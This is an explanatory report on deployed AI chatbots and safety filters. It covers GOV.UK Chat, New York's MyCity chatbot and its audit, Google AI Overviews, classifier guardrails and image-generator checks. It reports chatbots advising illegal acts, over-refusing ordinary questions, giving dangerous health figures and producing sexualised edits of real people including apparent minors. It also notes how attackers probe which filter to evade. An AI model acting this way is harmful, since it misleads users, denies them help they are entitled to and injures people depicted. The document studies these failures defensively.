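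The harm from acting on a wrong answer depends heavily on the direction of the error. The brother who gives away the house may face a bill he hasn't saved for, and LITRG reminds readers that the taxpayer remains responsible for complying with the rules. A mistaken "you don't qualify" may do as much damage and is less likely to be discovered, because someone who never claims a benefit gets no letter about it. People with a second income or an unusual household probably face a higher risk of error than the average suggests, since the exceptions in the rules exist for cases like theirs. People also tend to ask more than one question. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of a flaw, someone who asks five questions has a 41% chance of getting at least one flawed answer (1 − 0.9⁵).

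Neither organisation reports how often helpline staff, or people who read the guidance themselves, get the same questions wrong. That comparison would be more useful than the 90% figure for deciding whether to use the chatbot. The Government Digital Service claims that the chatbot outscores widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but it gives no scores for them.

Independent research on general models makes this claim plausible. For its CitizenQuery-UK benchmark, the Open Data Institute tested leading models on more than 22,000 artificial questions about public services and compared the replies with GOV.UK. The models were generally accurate, but each gave some badly wrong answers, and they did not always indicate when they lacked the information to answer. One reply stated that a pregnant woman could get a maternity grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. Another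 incorrectly stated that adding a former partner's name to a birth certificate required a court order. Making models answer more briefly lowered their accuracy, which is a problem for tools that have to fit their answers on a phone screen.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, its portal for city services. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services, and the city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages. In March 2024 the news organisation The Markup reported in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* that the chatbot was advising employers and landlords to act illegally.

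The chatbot said that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which the city forbids with a minor exception for small buildings. One reporter had once received the correct answer, but all ten of The Markup's staff who asked the same question got the wrong one. The chatbot also told users that employers could take their workers' tips. A housing lawyer who tried it after hearing of these tests was told that she could lock out a tenant and charge any rent she liked. Similar errors appeared in other languages.

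Since 2020 the city has required businesses to accept cash, but the chatbot replied that no such regulation existed. Perhaps the law was missing from the 2,000 pages, or the search didn't find it, or the model didn't use it. In the first two cases the chatbot had no evidence either way and should have replied that it had found nothing about cash.

City Hall kept the chatbot online. Offenhartz (2024) reports in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* that Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged that some answers were wrong but defended letting users find the faults as the normal way to develop technology. Days after the first report, the chatbot was still suggesting that an employer could fire a worker who complained of sexual harassment. It also advised that a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten if it told customers.

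The disclaimer changed quickly. A small note on the page had said that the chatbot might produce "incorrect, harmful or biased" content. A more prominent notice now told visitors to double-check answers using the links provided and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. A city spokesperson, quoted in Engadget's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024), cited these warnings as evidence of openness. But the chatbot often supplied no links to check, and because the warning was only text on the web page, it had no effect on what the model wrote. When reporters asked whether they could use the chatbot for professional business advice, it replied that they could, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior*.

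The city later moved from GPT-3.5 to the more capable GPT-4 and added controls on the replies, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). In March 2025 it extended the chatbot to general city services, using articles from 311, the city's information line.

### The audit and the denominator

In December 2025 the New York City Comptroller, the city's chief auditor, examined the whole portal and found the chatbot still unreliable (*Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System*, 2025). Its most noticeable fault was that it now declined questions it should have answered, nearly the opposite of its fault in 2024. In one of their own reports, staff at the technology office had listed 48 questions that the chatbot should have been able to answer, and it had failed to answer 23 of them, including one about who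 the mayor was. Users who asked about rubbish collection or business licences got a stock reply that its knowledge was limited to New York City government topics, even though both subjects are city government topics.

Small changes in wording could determine whether the tool answered a question. A question about summer camps "for kid 5 year old" failed, while "for 5 year old kid" succeeded. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also affected the result. Responses could differ even when the wording stayed the same. The auditors asked twice, in the same words, whether a restaurant could leave its rubbish five feet from the property line, and got the stock refusal the first time and a detailed answer the second. They warned that this inconsistency could particularly disadvantage people with learning disabilities or those who speak English as a second language.

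The technology office maintained that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors accepted its count of accurate answers but disputed the denominator. The office had divided by the number of prompts recorded in its question-and-response data, which was smaller than the number of questions users had asked. For example, if users asked 1,000 questions, the data included 900 of them, and staff marked 865 answers as accurate, the rate would be 96.1% by the office's method and 86.5% by the auditors'. When the auditors divided by all questions asked in August 2025, the city's rates fell to between 84.8% and 92.7%.

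The recalculation may be too harsh, because it counts every unrecorded question as a failure, and the chatbot may have answered some of them well. The city's rate, however, left out responses that its staff had classed as having "Room for Improvement". Neither percentage shows how often business owners got a usable answer, because that depends on what happened to the unrecorded questions.

The city and the auditors also disagreed about which denominator to use for user feedback. In July and August 2025, people asked just over 2,200 questions, and 70 users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Fifty of those 70 clicks, or 71%, were negative. The city reported negative feedback as about 2.25% of all responses, and the auditors objected that this counts everyone who clicked nothing as satisfied. But the 71% covers only the roughly 3% who clicked, and annoyed people may be more likely to click. The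 true share of dissatisfied users could be almost anywhere above 2%.

The city's technology office rejected the findings in a reply that the New York City Comptroller (2025) printed with the audit. The office said that the tool was 95–99% accurate and almost never hallucinated, that staff reviewed responses weekly for accuracy, relevance and bias, and that it already did red-teaming. It accused the auditors of relying on isolated examples "without proportional context" and argued that generative AI will sometimes give different answers to the same question.

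The complaint about isolated examples is partly fair, since the auditors acknowledged that their test results could not be generalized to all conversations. But the 23 unanswered questions came from the city's own report. The office's evidence of testing was a one-page summary from 2023, which the auditors found too short on detail to assess. Its weekly report for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent responses, although the auditors had found some just by asking a question twice.

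Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, decided to shut down the chatbot to save money. In January 2026, facing a $12 billion budget gap, he called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to an update to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses to break the law*.

### How the two projects differed

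Both chatbots drew on official pages, and New York's collection was far smaller, so using an approved source is not enough. The British developers cleaned their pages and weighted them by type and date. The New York auditors suspected that continual updates to the data were one cause of the inconsistent answers, but GOV.UK's guidance also changes.

GOV.UK Chat went through more than two years of prototypes and pilots before every app user could open it. Experts scored its conversations, and outside testers from the government's AI Security Institute tried to break it. New York, by contrast, released its chatbot to the public within months of the first commercial interest in such tools, labelled it a pilot, and relied largely on users to report errors. The difference is one of degree, because New York also reviewed responses weekly and the British team also learned from real users.

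GOV.UK Chat's stated policy is to give a partial answer or none rather than guess, and it leaves about one in eight in-scope questions unanswered. MyCity's chatbot at first answered legal questions it should have declined, and later refused questions about rubbish. It had apparently become more cautious without getting better at recognising which questions its pages covered. A deployer that measures only the accuracy of the answers given will miss this problem, because each refusal removes a possible error from the count.

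The city responded to criticism by strengthening its disclaimer, improving the model and narrowing the range of questions, but it disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations. The British team's best-documented correction, the clarifying questions, addressed a fault the team had found in its own pilot. The team has not yet faced a hostile audit that would show how it responds to outside criticism.

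New York's project also started with GPT-3.5 in 2023, while the current GOV.UK Chat uses much newer Claude models from Anthropic. The figures come from different questions, and different people marked the answers to different standards. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap, and nobody has run an experiment to separate their effects, such as putting New York's questions and pages through the British system.

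### Answers from the open web

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, also draw on retrieved pages, but these come from the web rather than an approved collection. When Google introduced the summaries in the United States in 2024, they drew criticism for misleading health advice, according to a BMJ blog. On 2 January 2026, the OECD incident database entry *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026) recorded new findings by the Guardian newspaper, including that the summaries gave dangerous recommendations for people with cancer and liver disease.

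In one of the Guardian's examples, people who searched Google for the normal range of liver blood tests got AI summaries with numbers that took no account of age, sex or ethnicity, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*. A patient with a worrying result could compare it with these numbers and conclude that she was healthy. Google removed the summaries for two such searches, and Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirmed that they were gone. International Business Times UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reported that slightly reworded searches could still produce a summary. Google would not discuss individual removals but said it acts when summaries lack context.

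Removing the summary for particular wordings is quick, and much better than leaving a dangerous answer in place. But people phrase the same worry in too many ways for a list to cover. The GOV.UK developers similarly rule out fixes for specific questions, because their fixes have to work across the whole site.

Google also relies on warnings. A later Guardian article, which the Irish Examiner ran as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reported that the warnings were missing when medical advice first appeared and that they came below the summary in smaller, lighter type. Google did not deny this.

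In the fullest later measurement, the AI company Oumi tested the summaries at the New York Times's request, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the resulting article as carried by the Miami Herald, reports that 85% of answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model, Gemini 3. But over the same months, the share of correct answers containing something that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

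*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) gives the same two percentages, but as shares of all 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both models, including those answered wrongly. If both sources are reporting the same measurement, the share among correct answers still rose, from about 42% to 60%. However, 158 questions is a small sample next to the 4,326 searches mentioned in the newspaper. In a larger set of 1,609 answers from Gemini 3, only 39% were both correct and fully supported.

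Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people really search for. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three points of each other on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version, which answers the objection about errors but not the one about real searches. Other reasons for caution are that Oumi sells tools for building models like the one that judged whether sources supported the answers, and that its staff hand-checked only a small sample of that model's verdicts. Oumi also assumed that Gemini had used only the cited fragments of each page, so some claims marked as unsupported may have had support elsewhere on the page.

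The links given with an answer often don't settle whether it is correct. One AI summary dated the opening of the Bob Marley Museum to 1987, a year late, and cited a Facebook post that didn't give the date, a vague travel blog, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. In another case, the search found the right page but the model misread it. The summary linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of members, which includes the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, and stated that there was no record of his induction.

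Another weakness of an open collection is that anyone can add to it. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post claiming he had beaten other technology journalists in a hot-dog-eating championship, which he had invented. A day later Google named him first among the journalists known for the sport and cited his victory. A groundedness check would have passed the answer because the page supported it. Google responded that its protections block the overwhelming majority of spam and that most such examples involve searches nobody would really make.

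## Filtering requests and outputs with classifiers

Deployers use classifiers to catch harmful content by scoring the user's request, the model's answer, or both. A groundedness check doesn't catch a harmful answer if a source, such as a web page, supports it.

### From a written rule to a score

A rule that a general chatbot must not help people commit fraud leaves too much open, so staff begin by writing a more detailed policy. It might forbid writing a message that pretends to come from a bank but allow explaining how to recognise one. A company with many such rules groups them into categories, each with its own threshold and action. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) report that the games platform Roblox has 25 categories, ranging from terrorism to mentions of politicians. They point out that talk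 of dating may be fine in a product for adults but wrong in one for under-18s. A company that uses a ready-made filter may therefore be enforcing somebody else's policy.

The classifier needs labelled examples of requests and answers that do and don't break the rules. Developers often generate these because they can't collect enough real violations. Nandwana and colleagues gave the policy to one language model, which wrote requests designed to break it. Three other models answered the requests, and further models labelled the results. The final training set, which also included public collections, had more than 384,000 examples.

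Labels written by machines contain mistakes, which the classifier learns. Nandwana and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of human experts and found that it caught about 90% of the violations and wrongly marked about 9% of the harmless examples. People labeled their test set, and a label counted only if two of three policy experts agreed on it. The set has 2,872 examples but just 14 of child exploitation and one of intellectual property theft, so a good overall score is little evidence of how well a classifier detects either.

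During training, software adjusts the classifier until its scores are close to the labels, which are 1 for a violation and 0 for harmless text. A new message might then score 0.83. Staff choose the threshold by trying several values on labelled examples. They should measure the result on different examples, because a threshold will seem to work better on the examples used to choose it than on others. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* describes its best thresholds as exploratory for this reason. A classifier may also need more than one threshold. *PGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail for tools that accept images, sets separate thresholds for requests and answers, and for text with and without a picture.

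When a classifier's score passes a threshold, the software can block the message, rewrite it, redirect the user, or flag the exchange for a person to read later. A fraud filter might flag anything above 0.5 and block only above 0.9. A victim who writes "I've just given a scammer my PIN" needs to be redirected to her bank, and blocking her message would delay that help.

### What each filter can see

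Suppose a man asks for a friendly text message in which a bank invites a customer to call back. He adds that he will send it to his neighbour and hopes she'll read out her password. The finished message would look like any other from a bank, so the fraud is evident only from his request. An input filter can block the request before the model writes anything, which also saves the computation needed to generate an answer.

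Another user asks how fraudsters win people's trust. An input filter should let that through, but the answer might become a script ready to send. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into production instructions after several paragraphs. Harmful text can also enter through a retrieved web page, which a filter on the user's message doesn't check. An input filter can also prevent safe replies to harmful requests. If it blocks a request for arson techniques, the model can't respond with a refusal or an account of how investigators recognise arson.

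Many deployers filter both requests and outputs. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, for example, runs both through several classifiers. Detecting harm that builds up over many messages requires checking the whole conversation.

An output filter usually reads the question as well as the answer, because a reply like "Sure, here is the recipe" can't be judged without it. In the first training set that Lenin and colleagues built, 98% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first word, so a classifier could do well by judging the question and ignoring the answer. When they tested their first version on questions that each had one safe and one unsafe answer, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. A filter with this fault will block a polite refusal because the question was harmful. The developers trained the classifier further on 106,043 answers designed around its mistakes and averaged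 the old and new versions, which cut false positives by 38%.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the chatbot receives 10 million messages a day and 0.1% of them break the rules. That makes 10,000 violations and 9,990,000 harmless messages. The table compares two thresholds for the same classifier.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 9,500 (95%) | 8,500 (85%) |
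| Violations missed | 500 | 1,500 |
| Harmless messages stopped | 99,900 (1%) | 9,990 (0.1%) |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8.7% | 46.0% |

The bottom row is the filter's precision. If b is the share of messages that break the rules, r the share of violations caught (the recall) and f the share of harmless messages stopped, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

At the lower threshold, this gives 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999), or 8.7%. The result is low even with a 1% false-positive rate because there are 999 harmless messages for every violation.

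Raising the threshold spares 89,910 harmless messages a day but lets through another 1,000 violations, or about 90 messages spared for each extra miss. The lower threshold is therefore better if one missed violation does more harm than 90 needless stops. That is probably the case for instructions that could get someone killed, but surely not for a rude limerick. What the system does after an alarm matters as much as the category of content. If it only adds a fraud helpline's number under the answer, false alarms do almost no harm. If it suspends the user's account, the lower threshold would suspend more than ten innocent people for every guilty one. If staff have to read every flagged message, the lower threshold would give them 109,400 a day instead of 18,490.

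A second check can improve on both thresholds. The PGuard paper describes using a lightweight classifier to score all the traffic and sending only what it flags to a slower guardrail that reasons about the case. Suppose the second check receives the 109,400 alarms from the lower threshold, confirms 95% of the real violations and clears 95% of the harmless messages. It would leave 9,025 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, a precision of 64%. The two checks together would miss 975 violations. The higher threshold produces more false alarms and misses more violations. The gain will be smaller in practice, because a message that misleads one classifier is more likely to mislead another.

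Published test results don't show any of this directly. Most papers report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), in percent. The filter at the lower threshold has an F1 of 97 on a test where half the examples are violations, but only 16 on the chatbot's real traffic. Deployers can use F1 to compare filters tested on the same examples, but not to predict how many alarms will be false.

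### Small classifiers, guard models and general models

A deployer can choose a small classifier with fewer than a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a guard model (a larger language model trained to judge text), or a general model such as GPT-5.5 with the policy in its prompt.

Small classifiers are much faster than large guard models. GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters and scores a text for every category in one pass, whereas most guard models write out their verdict piece by piece. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) timed it at 26 milliseconds for a short text, compared with 426 for Qwen3Guard, which has 8 billion parameters. On requests, GLiGuard averaged an F1 score of 87.7, while the best guard model reached 89.4. Larger models aren't necessarily more accurate, since ShieldGemma, the largest guard model in the comparison with 27 billion parameters,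 averaged only 69.6.

GLiGuard did much worse on answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous, with an F1 of 74.3 compared with 94.7 for a guard model called WildGuard. Zaratiana and colleagues say they still have to fix its sensitivity to harmless trigger words. For a public chatbot, this weakness could outweigh the 400 milliseconds saved, since people often ask how to kill weeds or a frozen computer program.

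Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *RealGuard*'s tests, one such model took 792 milliseconds per check and had an average score of 84.0, while Qwen3Guard took 64 milliseconds and averaged 84.5. RealGuard, which reasons without producing text, took 57 milliseconds and averaged 84.9. Qwen3Guard's time is much shorter here than in the GLiGuard tests, so the times can be compared only within one set of tests.

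The scores also depend on how testers count borderline cases. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for cases that some policies allow. Switching from the stricter to the looser way of counting this label raised its score on requests from 76 to 84 and lowered its score on answers from 81 to 79. The eight-point rise is larger than most gaps between rival products.

The evidence on general models is mixed. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, had several models judge complete answers. GPT-5.5 averaged an F1 of 86.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 78.7, both below Qwen3Guard's 88.5. But when Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, tested filters on requests, the older general model GPT-4o came out slightly ahead:

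| Model | Harmless requests judged correctly | Harmful requests judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57% | 96% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 64% | 94% |
| WildGuard | 92% | 89% |
| Granite Guardian | 92% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 87% |

With a general model, staff can change the policy by editing a prompt, without labelled examples or training. However, the deployer must run a large model a second time for each exchange, and the user waits while it runs.

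Nearly all these figures come from people testing their own product, which tends to finish at or near the top. Comparisons across many guards give conflicting results for the same guards. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 and found that the ShieldGemma models stopped safe content far more often than they missed unsafe content. In the law section of *Poly-Guard* (2025), ShieldGemma stopped none of the harmless examples in one small set, while Llama Guard 2 stopped all of them. The guards differ in size and the examples differ in subject, so both findings may be right. Deployers can't learn from either comparison how a guard will treat their own customers, and Microsoft advises companies to test its filters themselves.

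### Specialist subjects and other languages

In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value that a lender assigns to an asset. A request for ways to hide high haircuts therefore asks for help with deception, but it contains no word that a general filter would flag as harmful. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests filters on such requests in finance, medicine and law. OpenAI's moderation service scored an F1 of 0.5 out of 100, and Microsoft's Azure service scored 14.1. WildGuard scored 84.4, and the paper's own guard, which was trained on similar material, scored 93.3.

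The scores are near zero because services like OpenAI's look mainly for hate, violence, harassment and sexual content, and the haircut request contains none of these. A bank that relies on one of them for its chatbot is using a filter designed for a different problem. The labels in this test are also open to dispute. Choi and colleagues count as harmful a question about guaranteed profits from betting on every outcome across several bookmakers, though they acknowledge that the practice isn't always illegal. A filter that scored 100 on this test would therefore refuse some questions that a financial adviser would answer. Banking professionals checked only the finance labels.

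Classifiers make additional errors in languages other than English. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test built for African languages, found that every family of guard models scored highest in English, with a top score of 98.6. It warns that high English scores hide much weaker protection in languages with little training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which non-Latin script alone raises a text's harm score. A classifier with this fault could block ordinary questions written in Hindi.

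Training classifiers on more languages helps. A version of HaloGuard 2.0 trained on 17 languages averaged an F1 of 83.1 across them, five points above the best competing classifier. *CREST* (2025) trains a classifier on only 13 widely used languages, chosen to represent 100. But developers often create the training examples by translating English ones, and translation can't produce an insult or a type of fraud that exists only in Yoruba.

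*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested the refusals that models learn in training and found that 22 of 61 configurations were easier to mislead in English than in languages with little data. A deployer therefore can't assume which languages need its filter to make up for weak refusals.

### One check or several

The developers of GOV.UK Chat had to choose a filter in July 2024, before a pilot with the public. Testers had provoked answers that the team didn't believe rewording the prompt could prevent. *Output guardrails* (2024), the team's record of its decision, sets out three options for checking finished answers.

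The team could call a language model separately for each rule. It would then know which rule an answer had broken and could use a different model for each rule, but every call adds cost and delay. It could instead put all the rules into one prompt and make a single call, which is cheaper and faster, but the result is harder to interpret and a long prompt is more likely to go wrong. Or it could train a model on its own examples, which would probably be more accurate but would need a large training set and later retraining.

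The developers chose a single call to GPT-4o because it had tested well and they had a deadline. Separate checks also produce false alarms that add up, a drawback the record doesn't mention. Five independent checks that each stop 1% of good answers will together stop 4.9% of them. Zaratiana and colleagues saw a similar effect when they let GLiGuard's detectors for harm categories and for manipulation flag requests on their own. The F1 on plainly dangerous requests rose from 93.4 to 98.7, but on a set with more borderline cases it fell from 73.0 to 66.9.

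The team also chose to show users the same general message whichever check was triggered. A specific message, such as "this answer may contain legal advice", would help an honest person rephrase the question, but it would also help an attacker find out which check to get around. With the general message, someone who asks about compensation after an assault can't tell whether to reword the question, phone someone or give up.

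The team accepted the risk of both kinds of error for the time being. Missed violations were tolerable because the pilot was closed. In 2024 the team did not yet know how many good answers the check would stop, and noted that they would have to monitor this in live use because false positives would limit what the service could do. The Government Digital Service later reported that its guardrails had stopped all 508 attempts to trick the chatbot during two pilots. That is encouraging, although the count wouldn't include an attempt that succeeded unnoticed. The same post gives no figure for good answers stopped by mistake, so outsiders still can't tell how often that happens.

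### Checking text while the user reads it

GOV.UK Chat checks the whole answer before showing it, which contributes to its average wait of 10.7 seconds. Satisfaction rose when researchers simulated faster answers, and showing the text as the model writes it (streaming) also tested well. The developers are considering streaming but expect it to take substantial work, because they would have to redesign some of the guardrails.

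Lenin and colleagues explain that a filter that runs while a model is writing can make two mistakes that a filter on finished text can't. It can stop a harmless answer because the opening looks alarming. For example, it might block an answer that begins "To make this poison, you would first need" when the next words would have been "a licence". It can also detect the harm only after the user has read it.

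Their own filter scores the answer after every token and stops it if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. The higher limit catches very short harmful answers, while the lower one catches gradual drift without reacting to every isolated spike in the score. On one high-end chip handling 64 answers at once, the check takes 0.37 milliseconds per token, or about a tenth of a second for a 300-token answer. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains its filter to estimate where an unfinished answer is heading, so that it can act before the harm appears. *FreoStream* (2026) warns that filters of this kind often stop sensitive but harmless text.

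Yu and colleagues filter output one sentence at a time. Their software holds back each sentence while the filter checks it and the model generates the next, so the user stays one sentence behind. The filter caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and interrupted 7.4% of safe ones. The rate of interrupted safe answers should be lower in ordinary use, where questions are less contentious than those in the test, but even a 2% rate would soon draw complaints from users.

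Even a good filter raises more false alarms when it checks an answer repeatedly, because each check is another chance for error. On Yu and colleagues' test set, Qwen3Guard scored an F1 of 95.3 on finished answers. When they ran it after every sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe answers at least once. A deployer who switches to streaming therefore can't just run the same filter more often at the same threshold.

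Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two filtering modes that companies can choose between. By default, Microsoft's service releases text in chunks that have passed the filter. In the asynchronous mode, text appears immediately and the filter checks it afterwards, so the company's software must be able to remove words already on the screen. Microsoft recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

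A filter can detect a slur from the sentence that contains it, but it can't detect that an answer has left out the £10 charge for people on housing benefit until the answer is complete. If the answer is displayed as it is generated, the resident may already have read "£40" and closed the app. For a service like GOV.UK Chat, where a missing condition is a more likely fault than a slur, this is a good reason to keep checking whole answers before displaying them and to reduce the delay in other ways.

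### When the filter is down

Filters are separate pieces of software that sometimes crash or respond too slowly. The deployer has to decide beforehand whether the tool will then answer without a check, which engineers call failing open, or give no answer, which they call failing closed.

During a half-hour filter failure, the chatbot with 10 million daily messages would receive about 208,000 messages. Failing open would let through about 200 violations that the filter would normally catch. Failing closed would leave all 208,000 messages unanswered, though nearly all of them would be harmless. The kitchenware shop's chatbot should probably keep answering during a short failure, as long as questions about electrical safety still go to staff. A chatbot that people use when they are in distress should not send unchecked replies, but leaving those people without a reply could also be dangerous.

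When a classifier fails, a fallback is better than blocking everything or letting everything through. The tool can switch to answers that staff wrote in advance, limit itself to its safest topics, or use a small backup classifier on the deployer's own computers. It should also tell users that something is wrong and whom to contact. Letting everything through is also risky because an attacker who learns that the tool does this can try to overload the filter.

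Deployers who rent a filter should find out what it does by default and treat a late reply from it as a failure. If the software waits two seconds for the filter's result and then shows the answer anyway, the tool will show unchecked answers several times a day, even though nobody decided that it should.

### Harmless questions that filters block

The most common complaint about filters is that they block questions about health, law and sex, because these subjects share vocabulary with the harms that filters look for. For example, a nurse may ask about overdose limits, a tenant about what happens if she stops paying rent, or a teenager about how contraception works. A misinformation filter may block a parent who has heard that vaccines cause autism and asks whether it's true, so the parent doesn't see the correction.

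How often harmless requests are blocked depends heavily on the filter. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested two small filters on harmless clinical questions. Llama Guard blocked 6.4% of them and ShieldGemma 1.3%, although both caught more than 98% of the harmful ones. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a larger Llama Guard 3 blocked 43% of harmless requests, but many of those requests were unusual, with garbled spelling or wording that resembled an attack. In the law examples from Poly-Guard, the rates ranged from zero to 100%.

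*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found that participants seeking sexual health information sometimes preferred chatbots to health professionals, and often made decisions based on a chatbot's information alone. Censorship was among the factors that affected whether they used these tools. People who rely on a chatbot alone may have no other source in mind when it refuses to answer. They may also not check a wrong answer, which gives deployers a reason to be careful about what they let through.

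Defenders of strict filters reply that a blocked user can rephrase the question or see a doctor, while nobody can take back a dangerous answer. This argument is fair for requests that have no acceptable answer, but much weaker when the user is embarrassed, in a hurry or unable to pay for a lawyer. In the clinical results, the guard that blocked fewer harmless questions caught about as much harm, which weakens the claim that safety requires blocking them.

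Another approach is to filter the answer instead of the question. A filter trained to distinguish clinical explanations from instructions can allow the explanation given to a nurse and block the instructions. This works only if the filter's decision depends on the content of the answer, which deployers should test, as the 13.9% result for the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 shows.

Huang and colleagues propose a filter that adds advice to a request instead of blocking it. When the filter classifies a request as harmful, it attaches a short explanation of the risk, which the model receives along with the request. The filter also adds notes to some harmless requests, for example when the spelling is garbled or the model is likely to claim knowledge it doesn't have. In one example, the model gives a brief, age-appropriate answer to a factual question about reproduction that a blocking filter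 might have rejected. The filter correctly classified 95% of harmless requests, and the method increased response time by 2–10%, depending on how many requests were harmful.

However, the filter misjudged 14% of harmful requests, and even when it raises a warning, nothing blocks the output if the model doesn't follow it. Huang and colleagues' main comparison of answers covered garbled requests and questions that test a model's honesty about its limits, so it doesn't establish how well the advice prevents harm. A deployer could still use the advice for mid-range scores and block requests that score above a threshold such as 0.95. The teenager's question about contraception would then reach the model with a note attached, while the block would stop the request from the man with the fake bank message.

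## Checking image generators

A text filter can detect a fake bank message from its words, but the harm in a picture often depends on who is in it. For example, a customer using a greeting card company's photo-editing app might type "put her in a swimsuit". The request is harmless if the picture shows a cartoon mermaid, and abusive if it shows a colleague who doesn't know about it. The app therefore has to check the photograph and the finished picture as well as the words, though these checks can't establish whether the colleague agreed.

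### Checks on the request, the photograph and the result

A filter on the request stops blunt demands for sexual or extremist images, and many abusive requests are blunt. It misses requests that seem innocent unless you see the photograph that comes with them. If the company makes the filter strict enough to block every mention of swimwear, a customer can't make a card for her swimming club.

A classifier can estimate from the uploaded photograph whether it shows a real person, how old they are and how much they are wearing. The app could refuse to change the clothing of anyone who looks under 18, but a 16-year-old can easily pass for an adult. Treating everyone who looks under 25 as a child would catch most of these cases, but it would also block harmless edits for a lot of young adults.

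The company could avoid the question of consent by refusing to edit photographs of real people at all. This would protect the colleague, but it would also prevent customers from having their grandparents' wedding photograph restored. The company could instead refuse only changes to clothing, bodies and poses. Blocking famous faces is easier but protects few people. Public figures appeared in only 6% of a sample of images from xAI's chatbot Grok, according to *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European research group AI Forensics. The app could also accept only photographs that match a live selfie of the customer. That comes closest to checking consent, but the company would have to collect face data from every customer, and customers couldn't make cards that show their friends.

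A classifier that checks the finished picture works whatever the wording or language of the request, so it is probably the best single check for nudity. But it needs a definition of what to block, and many pictures fall between nude and fully clothed. Any definition based on bare skin will also miss some abuse. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives the example of an altered picture that removes a Muslim woman's hijab.

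Matching looks for copies of images that investigators or victims have already identified. The software reduces each picture to a short fingerprint, called a hash. In one simple method, it shrinks the picture to an 8 × 8 grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for the others. A resized copy might differ from the original in two or three of the 64 digits, while unrelated pictures typically differ in about half. The software reports a match when fewer digits differ than a set limit. According to AI Forensics, X uses hashes to detect known child abuse images and, through the service StopNCII.org, intimate images shared without consent. Matching can keep known abuse images from being used as raw material and can slow reposting, but it can't stop a newly generated image from being posted the first time, because that image isn't on any list yet.

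An image generator can also mark its output as generated, with a visible label or a hidden signal called a watermark. This helps when the harm comes from deception, as with a fake photograph of a minister taking a bribe. It does little when people use a fake picture to humiliate a colleague, because the picture can humiliate her even if viewers know it is fake.

Video needs the same checks on many more pictures. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless frames and its errors are independent, it will flag 21% of harmless clips (1 − 0.999²⁴⁰). The real figure should be lower because neighbouring frames look alike and tend to get the same result. Checking one frame a second reduces the false alarms to about 1%, but the classifier may then miss something that appears for half a second.

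### How Grok came to edit strangers' photographs

Grok's image generator drew criticism long before the events of last winter. In August 2024, when the main fear was fake pictures of election candidates, Fortune (2024) quoted the civil rights lawyer Alejandra Caraballo calling it "reckless". A year later, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" to Grok's website that produced adult content, including full nudity.

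On X, anyone could mention Grok under another person's photograph and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture as a public reply. Requests to undress people grew throughout December 2025. On 28 December, Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls who appeared to be between 12 and 16. A chatbot can write an apology without anyone at the company having looked into the matter, so the post doesn't establish that xAI knew. But the problem was already visible on X before the largest surge.

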